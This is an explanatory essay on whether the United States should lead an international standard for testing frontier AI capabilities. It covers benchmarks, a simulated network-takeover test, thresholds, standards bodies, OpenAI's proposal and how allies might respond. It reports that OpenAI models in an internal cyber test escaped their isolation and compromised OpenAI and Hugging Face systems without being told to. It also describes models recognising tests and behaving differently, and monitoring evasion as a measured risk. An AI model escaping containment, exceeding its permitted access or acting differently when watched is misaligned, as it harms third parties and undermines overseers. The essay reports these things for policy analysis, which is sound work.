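# Should the United States lead an international standard for testing AI capabilities, and how would other countries respond?

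## Capability tests, technical standards and the bodies that make them

Several governments now test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, for dangerous abilities such as finding flaws in software or helping someone make a weapon. They try to do some of this testing before the developer releases the model, which is called pre-deployment testing. No international agreement sets out how to run these tests, which results should count as too dangerous, or whose results other countries should trust. In September 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, asked the United States to lead in writing an international standard for these tests.

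The proposal is hard to judge as worded because "a standard for testing" could mean a laboratory method, a limit on acceptable danger, or a promise to accept another country's test results. A government might well want one of these and refuse another.

### What a capability test produces

A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. The most common kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that software grades to produce a score. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from an international network of government testing bodies, describes two main formats. The model either picks from given answers (multiple-choice) or writes its own (open-ended). A second language model often marks open-ended answers against a grading scheme.

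A model's test score depends on how the tester counts success. Suppose a model completes a task in three attempts out of ten. Its average success rate is 30%. But a tester can also count the task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, a measure called pass@k. If the attempts are independent, the expected pass@k score is 1 − 0.7^k, or 83% for five attempts and 97% for ten. Both measures are correct, but the average is more useful to a business that wants to know how reliable a tool is, while pass@k is more useful to a government worried about an attacker who loses little by failing and can try again.

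Elicitation is the effort, tools and prompting that a tester uses to draw out the most a model can do. The tester rewords the instructions, lets the model reason for longer, and looks at what changes. The score comes out too low if the tester does too little of this, and too high if the tester does so much on the same questions that the set-up becomes tuned to them. NAAIMES therefore recommends inspecting two to five items by hand, using about 70–80% of the material for tuning, and leaving the remaining 20–30% untouched until the final run. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and a very large benchmark could use a smaller share for tuning.

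A benchmark measures the model alone. An uplift trial measures people. One group attempts a task with the model's help, another attempts it with whatever people had before, such as an internet search, and the result is the difference between the groups. For weapons this is nearer to what governments fear, though it takes volunteers and supervisors where a benchmark takes a computer. Official guidance on such trials is still at an early stage: NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, opened a draft to comment on 24 November 2026, with a deadline in February 2027. (The "SI" is "Super Intelligence". Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that an order of 29 September had made it the federal government's preferred term for AI.)

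In red-teaming, the tester plays the attacker and reports a finding rather than a score, such as a form of words that gets a model to hand over instructions it normally refuses to give. This usually tests safeguards, the measures a developer adds to stop users from getting harmful output, rather than capability. A model that refuses every question about explosives scores zero on a test about explosives, even if it could answer them. A high capability score, in turn, doesn't show a government how hard it would be for an ordinary user to reach that capability through the public product. NAAIMES therefore wants testers to record whether the safeguards were on or off and to justify the choice. The capability result matters more for an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because whoever downloads the model can also try to strip out the safeguards.

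All of these tests share a complication: a model may recognise that it is probably being tested, and may then behave differently. Testers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Sometimes the model writes down its suspicion and the tester can read it, but a model that writes nothing of the kind may still have recognised the test.

### One cyber test, from task to release

Anthropic, another American developer, announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had tried earlier models on "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which the model breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Each puzzle tests a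 skill in isolation, whereas a real attack combines dozens of steps.

So AISI built a longer task, "The Last Ones", in which the model must take over a simulated company network in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that this would take humans 20 hours. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

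The score of 3 out of 10 applies to one version of the model, tested against one network with one token budget. Ten attempts is also a small sample, and a standard 95% confidence interval around the result runs from about 11% to 60%. Performance was still improving at the limit of the token budget, so an attacker with more money might do better. AISI later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

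AISI points out that the simulated network also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It therefore concluded only that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems once it has access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

To get from a score to a decision, someone has to set a threshold: the level of a measured capability that triggers extra safeguards or a decision. AISI attached none to its result. Developers write their own. OpenAI puts a model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

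- It can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them, at every level of severity and without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when someone gives it only a high-level goal.

OpenAI's threshold specifies "hardened" targets, but nothing in The Last Ones' network responds to an attack. A model could take over that network in ten out of ten attempts, and it would still be unclear whether the model had crossed the threshold.

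OpenAI had to apply the threshold to a model of its own a few months later. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, the company said that internal tests and expert assessments of its coming model Astra meant it could not rule out Critical capability. On 3 September it confirmed in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, and released the model broadly the same day, with stronger protections against harmful cyber use. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of the model's saved versions and closer monitoring among the measures. Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian news outlet, reported that Astra had scored 100% on a test named ExploitBench. A perfect score is awkward for measurement, since the benchmark can no longer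 separate a strong model from a stronger one. (Testers say that it is "saturated".)

Anthropic had made the opposite choice with Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* describes a programme that gave early access to selected technology, security and financial companies and to organisations that maintain critical software. The comparison is loose because the models differ and the companies made their decisions five months apart. Still, a better test would not by itself have made the two companies act alike. They would also have needed to agree on what a developer must do after a given result.

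### Standards, regulations and licences

A technical standard is an agreed written method or specification, and it binds no one until a law or a contract requires it. A regulation is law, and a regulator can punish those who break it. A licence is permission that a particular company must get before it does a particular thing.

A standard for The Last Ones, for example, might set out how to build the network and count the steps. A regulation might require every developer selling in a country to run the test and report the result. Under a licensing system, the developer could not release the model until an official had seen the result and approved the release.

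Much of what governments have written on testing so far carries even less force than a standard. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. The guide is voluntary and covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. Such a text becomes a formal international standard only if a recognised standards organisation adopts it. NIST is piloting that route through its "Zero Drafts" project. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) explains that NIST gathers views, writes a thorough preliminary draft, and submits it to a standards organisation after more rounds of comment. The first such draft, from July 2026, covers documentation. NIST has also published an outline for a draft on testing, which it intends to fit with ISO and IEC standards.

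The two main worldwide standards bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both in Geneva. They are associations of national standards bodies, not treaty organisations. Each participating country has one vote on a draft, and both the American and Chinese national bodies sit on their joint committee on AI. An ISO standard typically takes about three years from proposal to publication, which is a long time in a field where Astra followed Mythos Preview by five months.

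Europe has its own standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies of the EU countries and several neighbours, including Britain. The European Commission can ask them to write a standard to support an EU law. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard, the law presumes that a company following it meets the requirements it covers. A company may comply in another way, but it must then show that its approach meets those requirements.

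Someone also has to check that a standard is met, and the terms for this come from trade in goods. Conformity assessment means checking and certifying that a product meets a standard or a legal requirement. Accreditation formally confirms that a testing body is competent to carry out given tests. Mutual recognition is an agreement by each side to accept test results or certificates from the other's approved bodies. For an electric kettle, a laboratory does the conformity assessment, a national body accredits the laboratory, and mutual recognition means the manufacturer doesn't have to repeat the tests abroad.

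### Method, threshold and acceptance

An international standard for capability tests could fix any of these:

1. The method, meaning how to run the test. For The Last Ones that includes the design of the network, the number of attempts, the token budget, the version of the model, the state of its safeguards and the rule for counting a success.
2. The threshold, meaning which result triggers which response. It might be one full takeover in ten attempts, or five, or only a takeover of a defended network.
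3. Acceptance, meaning whether one country relies on another's result. If AISI reports 3 out of 10, a regulator elsewhere can use that figure or insist on running the test again.

Governments can agree on one of the three and differ on another. Police in different American states can test drivers with the same breath analyser, yet most states set the legal limit at a blood alcohol level of 0.08% and Utah sets it at 0.05%. In the same way, a country could accept AISI's figure and still apply a stricter limit than Britain would.

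Agreement on method looks the easiest to reach because much of it is a scientific question, but much work remains. According to NIST, testers in many AI evaluations do not state precisely what they measured, let alone show that the measurement is valid. They also use different terms, with some saying "benchmark" where others say "evaluation". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) is one attempt to organize the existing terms without inventing new ones. It is also hard to decide how much of the procedure a standard should specify. NAAIMES holds that scoring should always be the same across models, but that prompts need not be, since a prompt that suits one model can hold another back. A standard that dictated every prompt would make the procedure identical everywhere but could lead testers to underestimate what some models can do.

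Setting a threshold means judging how much risk a society should accept and who bears the burden of a delay, which no laboratory can settle. When the governments in the network met in San Diego in December 2025, they had not agreed even on an earlier step. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists as unresolved whether tests should rest on a "risk model", an account of how the measured ability would lead to actual harm. Without such an account, it is hard to justify setting the threshold at one score rather than another.

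Whether a government accepts another country's test results depends mostly on trust, and secrecy makes trust harder. The same list does not settle how much testers should publish, because details of a test for dangerous abilities can help an attacker. A government may therefore have to accept a foreign result without seeing the test questions.

### The testing bodies and their network

The US government's AI testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST within the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST. By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), but most of its published work carries the name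 CAISI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the center is responsible for testing models under voluntary agreements with developers, with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks, and for helping industry write voluntary standards. It is also meant to work with NIST staff to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards".

AISI, CAISI's British counterpart, also has no legal power to block a release. The European Union's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, enforces EU rules on general-purpose AI models. It can therefore make legal demands of developers, while CAISI and AISI depend on their cooperation.

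All three sides meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network, or NAAIMES). The US Commerce and State Departments hosted its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, when it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The Network changed its name at the San Diego meeting. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the change on 9 December 2025, along with a sharper focus on the science of measurement and a new role for Britain as the Network's coordinator. The new name omits "safety", a word the American and British institutes had already dropped from theirs.

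Washington and London describe the Network differently. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (February 2026) describes CAISI as the Network's founder, says the emerging consensus "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts", and includes countering authoritarian influence among the aims of American participation. The British announcement is about building trust in AI and supporting partners. The United States has made a substantive contribution at least on method, since the Network's guide openly builds on NIST AI 800-2.

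The Network completed that guide, its first, in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. Members had already agreed on some general principles, including that testers should state their objective before they start, report enough for others to repeat the work, and give the uncertainty in their results. The guide turns these principles into instructions, but NAAIMES limits it to automated tests that use existing benchmarks. It does not cover how to interpret results, so it does not address thresholds. It also excludes uplift trials, safeguard tests and "agentic" evaluations, in which a model uses tools and acts over many steps, as in The Last Ones. NAAIMES suggests, however, that many of the guide's practices also apply to agentic evaluations. Members plan to give agentic capabilities particular attention in their next round of guidance, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice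 and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

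## The case for a United States lead

In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026, OpenAI proposed building on the existing network of testing bodies, with the United States leading it. Two days later, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that countries need common standards to compare evidence and verify compliance (The Next Web, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026).

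### What OpenAI proposed

The United States would first bring other governments together. Institutes in Australia, Canada, Germany, France, Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and Britain would then work on the standards, with CAISI and national industry bodies running the process. Each government would decide what to do with the result. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, also reports that OpenAI wants the drafters to consult developers of open and closed models, independent experts and academics, and to favour no company, country or business model. The list of institutes adds Germany and India to the Network's membership and leaves out the European Union, whose AI Office can make legal demands of developers.

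The last step would leave each government free to write the standards into law, apply them only to the software it buys, or ignore them. OpenAI wrote that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements for AI models".

Much of the proposal concerns recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. OpenAI says that fully autonomous RSI is not happening today and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. It wants a common way to measure progress towards RSI, including how much research AI systems do on their own inside a company. AISI needed access to a model to run The Last Ones, its simulated network attack, but a tester measuring how much of a company's research is automated has to see the company's internal records.

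The standards would also cover human oversight, in particular which automated research processes should trigger immediate human review. Such a trigger is effectively a threshold, so the proposal goes beyond test methods.

*OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants common severity levels for incidents and agreed ways to track and report them, both in tests before release and in the real world. The company had recently had an incident that fell into both categories. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how its models, running with reduced safeguards in an internal cyber test, got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. A reporting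 rule that covered only released products could easily have missed this incident.

OpenAI compares its plan with aviation and financial stability, where countries share technical standards and keep their national authority. The comparison with finance holds up well, because the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, writes capital rules that have no legal force until national authorities adopt them. Aviation offers a good precedent for an American convener, since the United States hosted the 1944 Chicago conference that produced the governing treaty. But that treaty requires its members to recognise each other's certificates of airworthiness if the certificates meet minimum standards, whereas OpenAI's plan would leave each government free to ignore the standard and therefore any foreign test result.

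### From the June blueprint to September

OpenAI had floated more ambitious versions earlier in the year. In May, Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said that the United States could use its technical lead to start building a global body, with China as a possible member. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) compared such a body to the International Atomic Energy Agency. In July, Altman called for a "US-led international forum" in the *Financial Times*. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), his forum would make the technology available to countries and companies that take part and follow the rules. This access would give other governments a reason to join beyond any interest in good measurement.

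OpenAI published the domestic half of the plan in June, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law. It asked Congress to make CAISI permanent, fund it, and give it access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough staff and skill, the law would require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

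OpenAI wants the United States to make testing a legal duty, but says the international standards would be voluntary. These positions are consistent because the standards would describe how to test, while US law would require testing. For international work, the blueprint gives priority to shared ways of evaluating progress towards RSI. OpenAI argues that developers who can't see how far their rivals have got will feel more pressure to race. It suggests that the network of institutes could start with shared methods and later help governments assess whether others are keeping to agreed safeguards.

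Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the United States needs credible standards at home to lead abroad. In the essay, dated 9 September, he was still asking Congress to pass them.

### Where the developers and the secrets are

The simplest argument for an American lead is that most frontier AI developers are American. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a provision-by-provision reading of the OpenAI blueprint of the same name, puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies, although Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, is headquartered in London.

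Location matters because of timing. A government can pass a law that makes a company on its territory hand over an unreleased model. A foreign government mostly has to wait until the company wants to sell there, and then threaten to keep the product out. For RSI the difference is larger still. A model that does research inside a company may never go on sale, so a ban on selling it would have no effect. If governments want to know what such models are doing, the government with jurisdiction over the laboratory is in the best position to find out. (This gives Washington no hold over Chinese developers, of course.)

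OpenAI's other main argument is that the United States has the relevant expertise. The blueprint lists classified intelligence, secure computing, and knowledge of cyber defence and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This would help because someone who writes a test on weapons from published material can only check whether a model knows the published steps. Judging whether the model's answer would get an attacker past the hard part requires knowing where real weapons programmes got stuck.

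But the blueprint compares the federal government with private companies, which cannot replicate these assets. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* similarly compares it with the American states. Neither comparison shows that the United States is better placed than Britain or France, which also have nuclear weapons and intelligence services. The argument supports testing by a national government, but it favors the American government only to the extent that American agencies know more than allied agencies do.

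Khan also says that officials would need security clearances and data-sharing arrangements between agencies, and that neither exists in usable form. An international standard makes this harder, because most foreign governments can't inspect a test built on American secrets. The officials' expertise might improve the test but also make it harder for others to trust.

### One test instead of many

A common standard could also save developers a lot of work. Suppose that five developers each release four frontier models a year, and that ten governments each test every model. That makes 200 evaluations. If one government tests each model and the other nine accept the result, it makes 20. (These numbers are invented, but the saving grows with every country that starts testing.)

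The expense of testing is probably a smaller burden than the delays and security risks. Each evaluation takes time before a release, and testers often need a version of the model with its safeguards off. Every additional place with access to that version gives people another opportunity to steal or misuse it.

In the blueprint, OpenAI asks for common standards that would let audits work across jurisdictions. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes similar work by Appia, a standards initiative that aims to make companies' safety practices compatible across organisations and countries.

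A common method alone would not deliver the whole saving, though. If ten governments adopted the same test but each insisted on running it, the total would still be 200, and developers would only avoid preparing for ten different tests. To get from 200 to 20, governments have to accept each other's results, and the September proposal leaves that choice to them. Some repetition is also worth keeping, since a second laboratory can catch the first one's mistakes.

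### Standards, markets and China

The American government's own reasons to lead have more to do with influence than cost. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration said the United States should lead in AI "international diplomacy and security" and counter Chinese influence in standards bodies and international governance. It wants the State and Commerce Departments to promote American interests in those bodies. In *Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance*, Ian Reynolds of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls the aim reasonable because standards affect how states and companies behave.

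Whoever writes a standard can shape a market without naming any company. For example, a test might score a model as the public would use it, with the developer's filters running on the developer's own servers. A company that sells access through its own servers can do well on this test, but one that releases open-weight models can't, because whoever downloads the model decides which filters to run. Testing the model without filters would remove that advantage. Both designs are defensible, and the choice between them could decide which products a cautious government buys. If China's standards body wrote the test, it would face the same choice with different companies in mind.

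Reynolds argues that the administration's Action Plan includes testing frontier models at home and setting standards abroad but doesn't connect the two. He proposes connecting them with benchmarks, starting with military uses of AI. He bases the idea on confidence-building measures, which are planned steps that rivals take to make accidental war less likely, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. For example, countries could agree on tests of whether an AI system in a nuclear early-warning network works as expected and has safeguards against an accidental launch. Leading this work would advance the United States' own interests and make everyone somewhat safer.

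The argument works well for reliability, because a country gains when its rival's early-warning system does not fail. It is weaker for tests of dangerous capabilities, because a government may be happy for its own models to be good at breaking into networks and would rather not publish how good they are. Reynolds accepts that states may stay out of such a scheme to avoid revealing what they can do, but he thinks repeated dealings and creative incentives could bring them in. Of OpenAI's three subjects, incident reporting seems to fit his argument best, because two rivals can both benefit from knowing that an attack by an AI agent was an accident. Curi reports that American and Chinese officials had discussed, just before OpenAI published its plan, notifying each other of serious AI incidents.

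OpenAI says the standards should favour no country, but the administration wants to use standards to promote American interests, and NIST lists "U.S. dominance" of international standards among CAISI's purposes. The prospect of promoting American interests makes a lead attractive in Washington, but it also gives other governments a reason to read the drafts carefully.

### A common measure for slowing down

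Companies may also need a common standard so that they can slow down together. A company that slows down alone may lose ground. If several agree to slow down, each has to know that the others are doing it, which requires a measurement that means the same thing in every company.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that each laboratory adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction.

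Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and he welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve. He also explained why loss would make a poor limit by itself. It does not register reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the paper, sets the loss of several OpenAI models beside their scores on a general capability index:

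| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same problem, with scores of 130, 133 and 140 at almost the same loss.

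The summary gives two further drawbacks of a cap on loss. Developers can shift their loss by changing how they train the model or format the evaluation, and a cap could push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make progress. Each laboratory also measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two curves but not their levels, and a limit of 0.89 would not yet mean the same thing at every laboratory.

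Kaplan would therefore combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The companies seem to want to measure similar things. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The first two of these measures are close to the first two subjects on OpenAI's list.

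This is good evidence that companies need a common measure, but weaker evidence that the United States should supply it, because Kaplan is writing about cooperation between laboratories, which could hire a private body to do the measuring. A government has an advantage over a private body, however. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, and the American government is best placed to remove that worry for American companies. OpenAI's blueprint asks for "legal certainty" for developers who cooperate on safety.

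Secrecy also limits how well rival AI companies can monitor each other. METR, an independent evaluation group, studied how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. That concern is understandable, and it means two rivals can't rely on exchanging evidence. A body with access to both companies could tell each whether the other had crossed a limit, without revealing the details. METR could do this if every company let it in, and a government could pass a law requiring them to. Either approach would still require judgement, since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

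### A game with two standards

A simple game shows what a leader adds. The United States and a partner country each have their own standard. Each most wants both countries to use its own, but would rather use the other's than have two different standards. In each cell of the table, the first number is the American payoff and the second is the partner's. The payoffs are invented, and only their order and rough proportions matter.

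| | Partner uses the American standard | Partner uses its own standard |
|---|---|---|
| **United States uses the American standard** | 10, 6 | 3, 3 |
| **United States uses the partner's standard** | 0, 0 | 6, 10 |

Either common standard would be stable once adopted. If both countries use the American standard, the partner gets 6 and would drop to 3 by leaving. The United States faces the same payoffs if both use the partner's standard. The difficulty is therefore in choosing which standard to share.

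Now suppose the two countries choose at the same time, without knowing each other's choice. Let *p* be the probability that the United States sticks with its own standard. The partner expects 6*p* if it adopts the American standard and 3*p* + 10(1 − *p*) if it keeps its own. These are equal when *p* = 10/13, or about 77%. The game is symmetrical, so in one equilibrium each country sticks with its own standard 77% of the time. They then end up with a common standard only 36% of the time, and each can expect a payoff of about 4.6.

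If the United States instead moves first and commits to its standard, the partner gets 6 by following and 3 by refusing, so it follows. The United States gets 10. The partner's 6 is less than it hoped for but more than the 4.6 it could expect without a leader. The best argument for having a leader is that even the country that doesn't get its way can be better off.

If the partner commits first, the payoffs swap, and if both commit, each gets 3. The game therefore gives no reason to prefer the United States as leader, and the case for a US lead has to rest on the facts about jurisdiction and expertise.

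A partner might also refuse for reasons that the basic game leaves out:

- **It doubts that the leader will stick to the standard.** Let *q* be the chance that Washington abandons or guts the standard after the partner has adopted it, which leaves the partner with 0. Following is then worth 6(1 − *q*), and this beats 3 only if *q* is below one half.
- **It expects better terms later.** Suppose that refusing for a year would win a compromise standard worth 8 a year to each side. Over two years the partner gets 11 by holding out and 12 by following at once. Over three years it gets 19 by holding out and 18 by following, so refusal pays.
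- **It doesn't want a common standard at all.** If a rival values the shared American standard at 2, it prefers to keep its own and take 3, whoever leads. Some governments might also put a low value on rules that another country wrote for them, however good the rules are.

OpenAI's design helps with the first two. If the institutes draft together and reach the compromise worth 8, the partner will follow as long as *q* is below 5/8, and it has less to gain by waiting. Leading by convening the others is therefore more likely to attract followers than leading by writing the rules, but the United States gets 8 instead of 10.

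### Is OpenAI writing its own rules?

OpenAI would be one of the companies tested, and it already takes part in the ISO and IEC committee on AI. Khan notes that many commentators on the June blueprint asked why OpenAI had written it. Their suspicion is reasonable, because an established developer gains if the official test resembles what it already does and if preparing for the test costs newcomers more.

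Lehane responds that the present arrangement is worse. Frontier laboratories now "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks", and he wants to replace those rules with democratically accountable standards and independent verification. He would apply the requirements only to the few well-resourced laboratories at the frontier. Some of the measures OpenAI has asked for would also place burdens on the company. It supports annual independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, and a duty to notify an organisation promptly when a model in development breaks into its systems, as happened to Hugging Face. In September it endorsed four California bills, including some it had earlier declined to support.

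Khan's criticism of the provisions themselves is harder to answer. CAISI couldn't block a release, and if it worked slowly, it couldn't delay one past the deadline. There is no agreed way to measure RSI yet, and under the blueprint CAISI would develop one with the companies it is meant to measure. She also warns that if CAISI can keep revising its standards, the companies with the most technical skill will have ongoing opportunities to influence them. In June, Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails its tests. Anthropic is also a frontier developer with products to sell, so its proposal shows that a company's authorship doesn't determine how strict a proposal will be, and suggests that OpenAI could have proposed stricter rules.

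These concerns are mainly a reason not to let the companies design the tests, and the United States can lead without letting them do so. Khan suggests that with only about five laboratories to cover, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. Foreign institutes could also help, since OpenAI probably has less influence over testers in London, Tokyo or Singapore than it has in Washington. But under OpenAI's plan the drafting goes through CAISI, so those institutes would be a check on the company only if they could reject drafts they thought too weak.

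## The case for shared leadership, and the case for no common standard

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would run the process and foreign institutes would help write the standard. Some critics want a common standard but don't want a single country to lead it. Others, including much of the Trump administration, don't want a common standard, at least for now. Concessions to one group tend to upset the other. For example, giving foreign governments more say in the drafting would make the work look more like the "global governance" that American officials have rejected since 2025.

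### Would allies accept an American judge?

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers, is funded by the industry and answers to a federal regulator. Developers would give the body a model up to thirty days before release, and it would test the model for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first but later required to deploy a model in the United States.

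In their Council on Foreign Relations article *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy suggest that such a body could work. But they expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an American, industry-funded body as the arbiter of international standards. Vinh Nguyen and Elham Tabassi are hardly hostile to Washington, since Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at NIST.

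Part of their objection is about money. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies lost the public's trust because of this arrangement. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore keep AI companies' money away from the people who define "safe" and "tested", though companies could pay for shared testing equipment. OpenAI's September proposal mostly avoids this problem because CAISI is a government body.

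A US-led standard is still open to the objection that the body that sets it is American. This matters least if the standard covers only the testing method. If it also sets thresholds, officials in Washington are in effect deciding how much risk Koreans or Germans should bear. And if only American laboratories can run the test, allies also have to take the results on trust.

Nguyen and colleagues favor an American body rather than a neutral one, but would reserve seats on it from the start for allied governments and public-interest groups. They see a commercial reason for Washington to agree, since American models have to compete abroad with cheaper ones, and a certificate would be worth little there if the body issuing it had excluded the buyers' governments.

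Governments that are not close allies go further. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, Pakistan's defence minister wanted AI governance to rest on the legitimacy of the United Nations, according to a UN transcript. Sierra Leone's foreign minister called for a global framework to limit the power of a few countries and private companies. A year later, French president Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly that nobody wants to be a great power's vassal, according to 정 (2026) in *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*.

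These speeches show a mood, but not how any government would vote on a draft standard. None of the three speakers specifically discussed capability tests, and much of the 2025 debate concerned military AI. Nguyen and colleagues' prediction is plausible but untested, and they don't cite an allied official who has refused an American standard.

### Building on the Network

The easiest way to share the lead would be to use the Network, which Britain already coordinates. The Network's July guide shows that the United States can supply much of the content without running the process. The guide builds on a NIST draft but carries the names of ten members, so an ally can adopt it without seeming to defer to the United States.

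But the Network has only one African member, Kenya, and none from Latin America. India, Pakistan and China are not members either, so building on it would reassure Japan's government more than Sierra Leone's. The guide left out thresholds and agentic tests, so its success is only weak evidence that the members could agree on either.

Employees of the AI developers have also asked the US government to "support an international effort" to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, in an open letter published on 28 July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*. The blogger thezvi reported 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and the programmer Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on 2 August. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind,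 OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

The signatories wanted the option of slowing down, but they did not yet ask anyone to do so. The letter's use of the verb "support" fits shared leadership a little better than an American lead. However, the signatories sent their request to Washington, and they did not specify what the tools should be or who should write them.

A report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI risk dialogue with China, which began in September 2026, to develop joint guidelines on managing automated AI research. The two sides would also discuss how to verify that each was following the guidelines, for instance through third-party audits. American and Chinese companies set a small precedent when they signed the same safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024.

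IFP would also have the Network's national institutes work on the guidelines with countries outside the Network that have similar institutes, including China. Once they had agreed on good practice, they would take it to broader international groups. IFP would start with the institutes for their expertise, and go beyond the United States and China because developers from both use data centres in other countries. The White House has asserted that the Chinese developer Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on American chips in Thailand, so an arrangement that left out Thailand could miss an entire training run.

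These guidelines would be harder to agree on than a test method, because governments would be negotiating over how companies use their most valuable resources, not just how to count a model's successes. IFP wants to identify which automated research activities could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move computing power and staff to safety research or to spreading existing AI more widely.

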